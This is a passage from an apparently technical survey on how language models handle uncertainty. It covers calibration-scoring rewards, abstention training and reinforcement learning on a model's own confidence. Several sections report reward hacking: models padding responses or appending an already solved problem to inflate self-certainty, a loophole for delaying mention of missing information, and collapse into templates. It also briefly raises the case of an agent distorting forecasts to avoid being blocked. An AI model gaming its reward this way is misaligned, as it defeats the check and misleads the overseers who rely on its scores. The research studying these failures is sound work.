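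*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further by proposing a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and doesn't pursue goals in the world. One part generates theories, another answers questions using those theories, and both explicitly track uncertainty. The main argument for separating prediction from goals is that an agent with a goal may benefit from a distorted forecast, for instance if an honest one would lead someone to block its plan, while a predictor with no goals has no such incentive.

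Someone still has to define harm and set the guardrail's limit, and accurate forecasts of a badly defined harm offer little protection. Nobody can compute an exact posterior over all hypotheses about the world, so a real guardrail would rely on an approximation, and the guarantees might not apply to it. The 2024 paper ends with open problems that remain on the way to a practical system.

A cautious rule may also block too many actions. An unfamiliar action is often harmful under some plausible hypothesis, and blocking it prevents the agent from collecting the evidence that would rule that hypothesis out. This resembles the turn-off phenomenon in control engineering, where a controller is too uncertain to act and so never learns.

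*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern Branwen, 2016) argues that competition will favour systems that choose their own data, computations and experiments, because they should outperform systems that only answer questions. This economic objection applies to relying on predictors alone, and it has less force against using a predictor to check an agent.

Separating forecasting from action addresses the dangers of a system that does both. It doesn't help anyone who wants the predictor itself to act on its uncertainty, though supporters of the separation would see that as an advantage.

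### Why guessing pays

Developers have to change a model's training to change its own policy, and the usual way of scoring models gives them a poor starting point. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to respond only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates.

Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues state the general result that abstaining is never a model's best response under this scoring, whatever probability it assigns to the grader accepting each answer, because some answer always has a chance of earning a point.

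"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate responses on a ten-point scale, but even there an admission of ignorance may score below a fair response that contains invented facts.

OpenAI's web page *why language models hallucinate*, which covers the same argument, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three rows of the table are the page's figures. The last three are scores calculated from those figures, each with a different penalty for a wrong answer.

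| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Score with no penalty | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −0.04 | −0.51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −0.56 | −2.01 |

Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes first, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers as gpt-5-thinking-mini. With either penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores much higher, but both models would have done better by abstaining on every question. Nobody had told the models about a penalty, so the table shows how scoring changes the ranking, not how well the models would respond to a penalty.

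Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence target in each question. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the rule from the earlier quiz example, with both the threshold and the penalty stated. (For a target of 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2 points, but its own formula gives 3.)

The target has to be explicit because different penalties call for different amounts of caution. One model can be best at every penalty only if the test states the penalty. Otherwise, a developer has to guess how cautious to make the model. Kalai and colleagues also want the targets added to established tests such as SWE-bench, which measures programming, because developers can ignore a specialised hallucination test and still lead the main rankings.

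This argument offers another explanation for models that answer regardless of their confidence. They may have correctly learned a decision rule from a scoring system in which the right threshold is zero, which means answering at any level of confidence.

But new scoring on tests would not be enough by itself. Moon used targets of this kind, and the small models hardly responded to them. For a model to respond to the target, the target has to affect the reward during training. Even then, the model would have many gaps in its knowledge. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues trace unavoidable errors after pretraining to facts without repeated support in the training data. Better scoring changes how a model handles these gaps but doesn't change their number.

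### Paying for an honest report

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Reinforcement learning for reasoning nearly always gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q as well, and used the reward

correctness − (q − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in a probability forecast.

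Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The model receives 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong, so its expected reward is

p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last form shows that the best report is the honest one, q = p, which scores p² on average. An answer with a 90% chance of being right then scores an average of 0.81, and one with a 60% chance scores 0.36, so a model still does better by choosing the answer more likely to be right. It can't gain by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting a confidence of 0, because that scores 0.

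Not every honest scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest model earns on average p minus the entropy of the outcome. Using natural logarithms, this is about −0.19 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right. The model would do better to give an obviously wrong answer and report zero confidence in it, which scores 0. The same is true at any confidence below about 65%. Damani and colleagues show that the scoring rule has to be bounded to avoid this problem.

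They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped into ten bands by confidence.

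| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness, plus a separate model trained to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Brier-score reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

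The Brier-score reward reduced accuracy by almost nothing. Its benefit carried over only partly to new subjects, where the calibration error was seven times as high as on HotpotQA. In a similar experiment on mathematics, the reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant of the training that first showed the model examples of good reasoning about uncertainty improved calibration further, but considerably reduced accuracy on other subjects.

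Training with the Brier score also made the model's confidence reports more useful to a rule outside the model. After ordinary training on HotpotQA, a right answer was no more likely than a wrong one to have the higher stated confidence. After training with the Brier score, the right answer had the higher confidence 69% of the time on HotpotQA and 68% on the other datasets. When the model answered a question several times, Damani and colleagues weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, which improved accuracy.

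### The same number as a report and as a cut-off

A model can report its uncertainty honestly without changing anything else it does. In the reward used by Damani and colleagues, "I don't know" counts as an incorrect answer and scores 0 with a stated confidence of 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, honestly reported, scores 0.0025 on average. Guessing is never worse than abstaining, so the best policy is to answer every question and state low confidence in the answers that are probably wrong. A reader or a program can act on the stated confidence, but this reward gives the model no reason to do so itself.

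A small change would make the same mathematics reward an action. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, and each question states a value of t drawn at random between 0 and 1. A model that answers whenever t is below some cut-off q earns, on average,

pq + (1 − q²)/2 = 1/2 + (2pq − q²)/2.

This is half the expected Brier-score reward plus a constant, so the best cut-off is again q = p. Moon notes more generally that scoring rules which reward honesty are mixtures of threshold scores. With the Brier score, the model writes down its confidence, whereas here it reveals its confidence by which offers it accepts, like Ramsey's traveller deciding how far to walk for directions. Although the rewards are mathematically equivalent, a network that has learned to write the right number may not have learned to accept the right offers.

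### Hedges that match the model's own doubt

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, also trained the model's stated confidence, but mainly to match its intrinsic confidence. They estimated intrinsic confidence from how consistently the model gave the same answer when sampled repeatedly. A model that always gives the same wrong date would therefore be faithful if it stated the date with certainty. To limit such cases, they also rewarded correctness and agreement between confidence and correctness.

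The new element was a second judgement. After the model had written a response with a confidence score for each sentence, the researchers asked it to predict what share of those scores would match its intrinsic confidence. Let F be the true share and G the prediction. If a response was more faithful than the average response to the same question, they multiplied that part of its training signal by

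2 − (F − G)².

A model that scores 0.8 and predicts 0.8 receives the full factor of 2. If it predicts 0, the factor drops to 1.36. The training therefore favours faithful responses when the model also predicts their faithfulness accurately.

Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested them on ten datasets, including mathematics and science. On their measure of faithfulness, where 1 is perfect, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.54 to 0.83. GPT-5 scored 0.61, even with a prompt designed to help it.

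With ordinary reinforcement learning, such gains can easily fail to transfer to other datasets. Without the second judgement, Qwen3-8B reached 0.75 on PopQA itself but only 0.20 on HaluEval, a dataset about hallucination, and its average fell slightly, to 0.51. With the second judgement, it scored at least 0.82 on every dataset. Llama gained less from the second judgement because ordinary training had already raised its average to 0.77.

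The researchers turned the scores into natural language by passing each response to a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with a list of suitable hedges. The trained model produced the numerical scores itself, while Gemini added phrases like "probably" and "I think". Liu and colleagues suggest that better self-assessment may help models abstain more reliably. Their main tests measured the confidence that models reported, so they can't show whether a model that reports 20% also stops, searches or asks.

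### Paying for the action

The most direct method is to reward the model for abstaining when it should. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to questions that lack some of the information needed to answer them, such as a school mathematics problem with one number removed. It reports that reasoning models often detected the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning but continued anyway, sometimes inventing a plausible value for the missing number.

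Their reward has two parts. The model earns credit for a correct answer to an answerable question or for abstaining on an unanswerable one, and loses credit for reasoning that continues after it has noticed the gap. If the reasoning has n sentences and first mentions missing information in sentence k, the reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × correctness − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

A model that detects the gap at sentence 10 of its reasoning and abstains after sentence 40 scores 0.625. If it abstains after sentence 12, it scores about 0.92. If it guesses after sentence 40, it scores 0.125.

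The formula has a loophole, because a model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later. If it first mentioned the gap in sentence 38 of 40, abstaining would earn 0.975. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this and found that the models had shortened their reasoning instead.

They trained four models, three with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. In the results section, the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points (the abstract gives 14.7%). Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. A simpler reward that credited correct answers and correct abstentions but ignored length also improved abstention, and it lowered accuracy by 2 points. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from rewarding abstention at all, as Kalai and colleagues would predict.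 A plain penalty for length lowered accuracy by 9 points.

These gains may not carry over to new tasks. The test questions were new, but they came from the same two benchmarks as the training questions, and the prompt included a warning that information might be missing. Information missing from the question is also just one reason to abstain. A model that has learned to detect incomplete problems may still guess the birthday of someone it has no information about.

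Moon tried to train a more general rule, in which the right decision depends on both confidence and the stated threshold. After training on two thresholds, OLMo 3 7B did not respond consistently to thresholds it hadn't seen, and adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but it failed a test Moon had specified in advance, mainly because its decisions too often differed from the rule it had been trained on. This version came from a single training run.

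Moon summarises other attempts that had similar trouble. In one, a model trained by reinforcement learning with the threshold in its prompt did not adjust its decisions to the threshold. In another, a single model trained on many penalties responded weakly to the penalty, while separate models, each trained for one penalty, beat an outside threshold when the penalty was high. Reinforcement learning can also produce a model that always abstains, presumably because abstaining is safe early in training, when most answers are wrong.

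| Method | What the reward or training target covers | Evidence on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Correct answers and honest confidence | Better calibration on six other datasets, though much less than on the training task |
| Liu and colleagues | Mainly confidence that matches the model's consistency | Strong on ten datasets after training on one |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Correct answers, correct abstentions and short reasoning | New questions from the training benchmarks only |
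| Moon | Answering or abstaining at a stated threshold | Inconsistent at new thresholds |

So far, honest reports of uncertainty have transferred to new subjects better than good decisions have. This may be partly because a report means the same thing in every task, while the right action depends on the options and their consequences. These results come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may learn a more general rule.

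A trained policy is the model's own in that it persists after the reward is gone, but it may still not depend on uncertainty. Adding a line to the prompt stopped OLMo from abstaining, which suggests that training had tied its abstentions at least partly to the prompt's wording. Researchers could check whether a trained policy depends on uncertainty by using tasks outside the model's training and steering its confidence, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma.

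## What happens when a model's confidence becomes its own reward

The Brier-score reward works only if someone knows the right answers. In 2025 several groups rewarded models for confidence alone, hoping to train them on questions whose answers nobody has or can easily check. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang et al., 2025) calls this reinforcement learning from internal feedback. This method is the most literal way for uncertainty to act on a policy, since a number computed from the model's own probabilities determines how its weights are updated.

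The rest of the training is ordinary. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model writes several responses to the same question and each response i earns a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes each response's advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Internal feedback replaces the usual reward for a right answer with a measure of confidence.

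### Ways to score confidence

Suppose a response has T tokens, and let pₜ be the model's distribution over its vocabulary when it writes token t. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward negative token entropy,

−(1/T) Σ H(pₜ),

where H is the entropy and the sum runs over the tokens. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, use the total instead of the average. They also try the log-probability of the whole response,

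Σ log pₜ(yₜ),

where yₜ is the token the model actually wrote. Zhao and colleagues use self-certainty,

(1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ),

which is the average KL divergence from U, a distribution that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, to the model's own.

The table gives the three rewards, in bits, for a single choice between two tokens.

| Reward | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.99 and 0.01 |
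|---|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy | −0.97 | −0.47 | −0.08 |
| Log-probability, if the model writes the likelier token | −0.74 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Self-certainty | 0.03 | 0.74 | 2.33 |

All three rise with confidence. The first two can't exceed zero, but self-certainty has no upper limit because it keeps growing as the unlikely token becomes less likely.

Rewards can also come from majority voting. In *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers a question many times, and the algorithm treats the most common answer as correct. A response earns a reward of 1 if it gives that answer and 0 otherwise. With enough samples, voting therefore rewards the model for giving the answer it was already most likely to give. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* describes a variant that minimises semantic entropy, a measure of how much the answers vary in meaning.

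### Ten questions

Suppose a model answers ten two-choice questions. It gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.6 on every question, and that answer is right on seven of them. If the model samples its answers, it is right 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4).

We train the model with the log-probability reward. The preferred answer gets a reward of −0.74 and the other gets −1.32, so the update makes the preferred answer more likely. This happens on all ten questions, including the three where the preferred answer is wrong. At a probability of 0.7, the rewards are −0.51 and −1.74, so the gap is larger.

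The last column of the table gives the total score of a program that outputs the model's preferred answer only if the model's confidence is at least 75%. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3.

| Probability of the preferred answer | Accuracy when sampling | How often the preferred answer is right | Program's score on ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 54% | 70% | 0 (always abstains) |
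| 0.7 | 58% | 70% | 0 (always abstains) |
| 0.9 | 66% | 70% | −2 |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | −2 |

Accuracy stops rising at 70% because every update on the other three questions moves the model away from the right answer. The model starts out underconfident by 10 percentage points, is perfectly calibrated when its confidence reaches 0.7, and ends up overconfident by 30 points. A reward that compared confidence with the truth would have rewarded the model for stopping at 0.7.

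Before the training, always picking the model's likelier answer would already have been right 70% of the time. The training only moved that rule into the weights, and it destroyed information in doing so. When the wrong answer to one of the three hard questions has a probability of 0.6, eight samples include the right answer 98% of the time. Once that probability reaches 0.999, they include it less than 1% of the time. The mistake stays in the weights, whereas a mistake that comes from a model treating its own guess as evidence in a conversation disappears when the conversation ends.

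Negative entropy and self-certainty work less directly. They score the whole distribution, so they can't favour one answer over the other when the answer is a single token. Instead, they reinforce the reasoning before the answer when it leaves the model with little doubt. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence in the last few tokens of a response correlated most strongly with accuracy.

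### What the training gained

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 math problems. They tested it on two math datasets (GSM8K and MATH500) and two programming datasets (LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval-O).

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
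| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding self-certainty produced most of the gain in mathematics that rewarding correct answers did. It produced a larger gain in programming, although the training included no programs. These improvements go beyond the ten-question example because less random sampling can't explain them. Zhao and colleagues always took the model's most likely token in their tests. The models also learned to reason at greater length, and a better way of reasoning about one problem can help with others.

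Some of the gain may only be better formatting, since a model that works out the right number but puts it in the wrong place gets no credit. Prabhudesai and colleagues checked this by training the same models with a reward for correct formatting alone. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 76.2% to 77.4% with the formatting reward and to 82.3% with the entropy reward. On AIME, a set of 30 hard competition problems, accuracy rose from 11.0% to 15.6% with the formatting reward and to 27.0% with the entropy reward. Training with random rewards also raised it to 15.6%. So formatting explains part of the gain but not all of it. However, on every dataset except GSM8K, the researchers trained the models on the test questions, without the answers. On GSM8K, where they used separate questions for training and testing, this model gained only half a point.

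Agarwal and colleagues report that, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, their entropy rewards matched or beat standard methods trained on 60,000 labelled examples. Llama 3.1 8B gained less, perhaps because it started out weaker at mathematics. The method gave no improvement on a task about predicting individuals' values, where confidence is a poor guide to quality.

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the fairest comparison between rewards. They trained three models under identical settings and averaged the results over twelve mathematics and science benchmarks.

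| Reward | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.7% | 24.0% | 39.2% |
| Most common answer | 27.1% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Self-certainty | 24.9% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| Correct answers | 27.6% | 36.1% | 43.8% |

Self-certainty helped both Qwen models and did almost nothing for Llama. Using the correct answers added little beyond voting, which suggests that most of the improvement came from abilities the models already had. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* supports this explanation. It reports substantial gains from a single unlabelled example and about ten updates, which is too little training to teach a model much mathematics. To rule out earlier exposure to the test questions, the researchers pretrained their own model after removing overlaps with those questions from the data.

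The figures for the internal rewards are also flattering because they rely on validation accuracy, which someone with no answers couldn't measure. Lu and colleagues used each rival method's best checkpoint, the saved version of the model with the highest accuracy on a validation set. Agarwal and colleagues also used a validation set to decide when to stop training, a choice that matters a great deal.

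### Why the entropy keeps falling

Entropy also falls in ordinary reinforcement learning, and Cui and colleagues explained why in 2025. According to the summary in *SCARL* (Ke, Zhou and Wu, 2026), entropy falls when log-probability and advantage have a positive covariance, meaning that the responses a model is already likely to produce also tend to earn higher rewards.

The simplest case is an update that adds a small multiple η of each answer's advantage to its logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The entropy then changes by approximately

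−η × Cov(log p, A).

In the ten-question example, suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the advantage is the reward minus its mean. On the seven questions where the preferred answer is right, the covariance is +0.14, so entropy falls. On the other three, the covariance is −0.14, so entropy rises as the right answer becomes more likely, and falls only after that answer's probability passes 0.5. The model eventually gets all ten questions right.

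With the log-probability reward, the advantage is the log-probability minus a constant. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is then the variance of the log-probability, which can't be negative. It is +0.08 on all ten questions, whichever answer is right. This reward can therefore only lower entropy, while ordinary rewards can raise or lower it depending on which answer is right. Entropy stops falling only when the model is certain or the answers are exactly tied.

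*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) reports Cui and colleagues' finding that, in ordinary training, about 94% of the fall in entropy came in the earliest steps and roughly 0.02% of the tokens drove it.

### From certainty to nonsense

In the ten-question example, accuracy settles at 70%. Real training can end much worse, because a model that writes long responses can raise its average confidence without becoming surer of the answer. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 bits. If the model adds 100 tokens of predictable text with an average entropy of 0.01 bits, the average for the whole response falls by almost half, to about 0.26 bits, and the reward improves even though the answer is the same.

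Zhao and colleagues saw this happen when they used a fixed model to compute self-certainty. Around the 100th update, the model being trained began adding an easy, already solved problem to its answers. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. When the researchers instead computed self-certainty with the current version of the model being trained, training remained stable, and they concluded that this change prevents the exploit.

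Results from longer training contradict that conclusion. In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with the same settings but trained for 300 steps, about six passes through the data. The model trained on self-certainty learned to append unrelated questions, while those trained on the two entropy rewards repeated themselves without solving the problem.

A model can also raise its average confidence by leaving out uncertain tokens. Joarder and colleagues found that rewarding self-certainty alone reduced responses to templates of about 100 tokens. They note that words such as "however", "because" and "suppose" tend to have high entropy, so the reward discourages them. Models often use these words when changing direction or testing an idea, so training against them may remove one way that doubt affects the rest of the text.

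Voting doesn't depend on the confidence of each token, but its reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds a majority, according to *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Once a wrong answer leads, every response that gives it earns a reward and its lead grows, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates. Small samples add to the risk. If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 and the model answers only five times, the wrong answer wins the vote 32% of the time. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that voting discards everything but the winning answer, even how close the vote was.

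### When collapse sets in, and what delays it

All three confidence rewards in Ghimire and colleagues' experiment raised accuracy sharply during the first pass through the data. All three later failed, token entropy first, then log-probability, and finally self-certainty. Over the whole run, the rewards had almost no correlation with accuracy, so a researcher without correct answers could not have used them to tell when to stop training.

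Joarder and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for up to 340 steps, and the models trained with a single internal reward ended at 0.0% on GSM8K. Lu and colleagues saw the same divergence in two newer models, whose self-certainty rose while their accuracy on mathematics fell to zero.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how useful confidence is before this point. Zhao and colleagues found that training on self-certainty made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, while Ghimire and colleagues found that confidence couldn't reliably separate them. Both groups agree that the training raised confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones, so a threshold set before training would let more mistakes through.

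The proposed remedies differ mainly in whether they use any evidence from outside the model. Joarder and colleagues use only the model's own outputs. They combine self-certainty with a reward for agreement between answers because the two fail in different ways. Self-certainty produces short templates, while agreement alone produces longer and more erratic responses. This combination still broke down at around step 240. They then penalised changes to the 2% of tokens with the highest covariance between log-probability and advantage, and the model kept about 89% of its peak accuracy on GSM8K to the end of training. The penalty delayed the breakdown considerably, but the experiment can't show what would happen after step 340.

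Lu and colleagues also use only internal signals. They sort the tokens of each response from most to least certain and compare responses at several points in this ranking. A response wins a comparison if its tokens are more certain at enough of those points, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the others. This makes padding a response with easy tokens less likely to earn the reward. On Qwen3-1.7B, the final checkpoint averaged 45.3%, compared with 46.6% for the best one, so little of the gain was lost. The final checkpoint also beat training on correct answers, which averaged 43.8%.

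Ghimire and colleagues add a second model that checks the reasoning step by step. Its score alone was also an unreliable reward, because the trained model eventually stopped putting its final answer in the required format. Combining the score with self-certainty kept training stable and raised average results about 34% above those from self-certainty alone. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes checking answers with a tool, so that a popular wrong answer can lose its reward.

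Outside checks have an advantage over better internal rewards because they don't rely on the model's own probabilities. In the ten-question example, two internal signals from the same probabilities will both favour the wrong answer on the same three questions. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more vulnerable to miscalibration and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence.

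### Rewarding uncertainty instead

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long used entropy with the opposite sign. They add a bonus for it, so the agent maximises

expected reward + α × H(policy),

where α sets the size of the bonus. *The Role of Entropy in Guiding a Connection Prover* (2021), which concerns a program that searches for mathematical proofs, explains the purpose. Without the bonus, a policy can become overconfident in a mediocre strategy and stop exploring before it finds a better one.

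For a single choice, the best policy under this objective picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(reward/α), if we measure entropy with natural logarithms. Suppose there are two answers, a right one that earns 1 and a wrong one that earns 0. With α at 0.5, the policy gives the right answer 88% of the time, and with α at 0.2, more than 99%. With no reward, it picks between the two at random. Like confidence, the bonus therefore can't replace a reward. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on entropy alone improved a language model at first and then ruined it.

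An entropy bonus rewards varied actions, whether or not the agent can learn from them. Curiosity bonuses are more closely tied to uncertainty about the world. Some reward the agent when an action's outcome differs from what its predictive model predicted, which draws the agent towards things it can't yet predict. But prediction error includes aleatoric uncertainty, so an agent with this bonus could spend all its time tossing a coin.

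*SCARL* describes a recent way to favour uncertain responses without rewarding uncertainty itself. The method rewards correct answers as usual and uses confidence only to set the size of each update. It first converts the probabilities of the responses in a group into shares that sum to 1. A correct response with share p gets a raw weight of 1 − p, and a wrong one gets p. The algorithm then rescales the weights so that they average 1 among the correct responses and 1 among the wrong ones, and multiplies each response's advantage by its weight.

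Suppose a group has two right responses with shares of 0.4 and 0.1, and two wrong ones with the same shares. The right responses have raw weights of 0.6 and 0.9, which become 0.8 and 1.2. The wrong ones have raw weights of 0.4 and 0.1, which become 1.6 and 0.4. Training therefore strengthens the less confident right response more than the other, and it corrects the confident mistake four times as strongly as the tentative one.

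Ke and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 150 steps and measured coverage, or how often at least one of 32 sampled answers was right, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. In the example, sharpening eliminates coverage on the three hard questions. The figures come from each method's best checkpoint.

| Training | At least one right answer in 32 |
|---|---|
| None | 54.5% |
| GRPO | 66.0% |
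| DAPO, a refinement of GRPO | 67.1% |
| DAPO with SCARL | 69.5% |
| Entropy Advantage Shaping | 64.7% |
| UCAS, another confidence-aware method | 59.9% |

SCARL also kept entropy higher during training and helped in 14 of 16 combinations of models and algorithms, though the average improvement was only 1 point. Two other methods that took account of the model's uncertainty did worse than plain GRPO. When Ke and colleagues changed SCARL so that the weights no longer depended on whether a response was right, the gain disappeared.

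### Which sign helps

With no outside check, the result depends on how often the model's preferred answer is right. If this happens on a share s of two-answer questions, and the model gives its preferred answer a probability q, sampling is right with probability

sq + (1 − s)(1 − q).

Raising q increases accuracy if s is above one half and reduces it if s is below. If the preferred answer had been right on only three of the ten questions, the same training would have lowered accuracy from 46% to 30%. This agrees with Agarwal and colleagues' results, in which the method worked best for models that were already good at the task and failed where confidence did not indicate quality.

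Variety is more useful when an outside check determines the reward. A wrong guess then uses one sample but provides information, as it did for the gambler with two slot machines. On the three hard questions, a model that still gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 will often produce it, earn the reward and learn from it. Variety matters even more for a policy that starts untrained, such as a robot learning to walk, because it has no good behavior to reinforce.

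The order of training matters for the same reason. If developers first train a model on its own confidence and later obtain the correct answers, the model may almost never produce the answers it needs to learn. Rewarding confidence is therefore riskiest before further training and safest as a short, final step for a model that is usually right.
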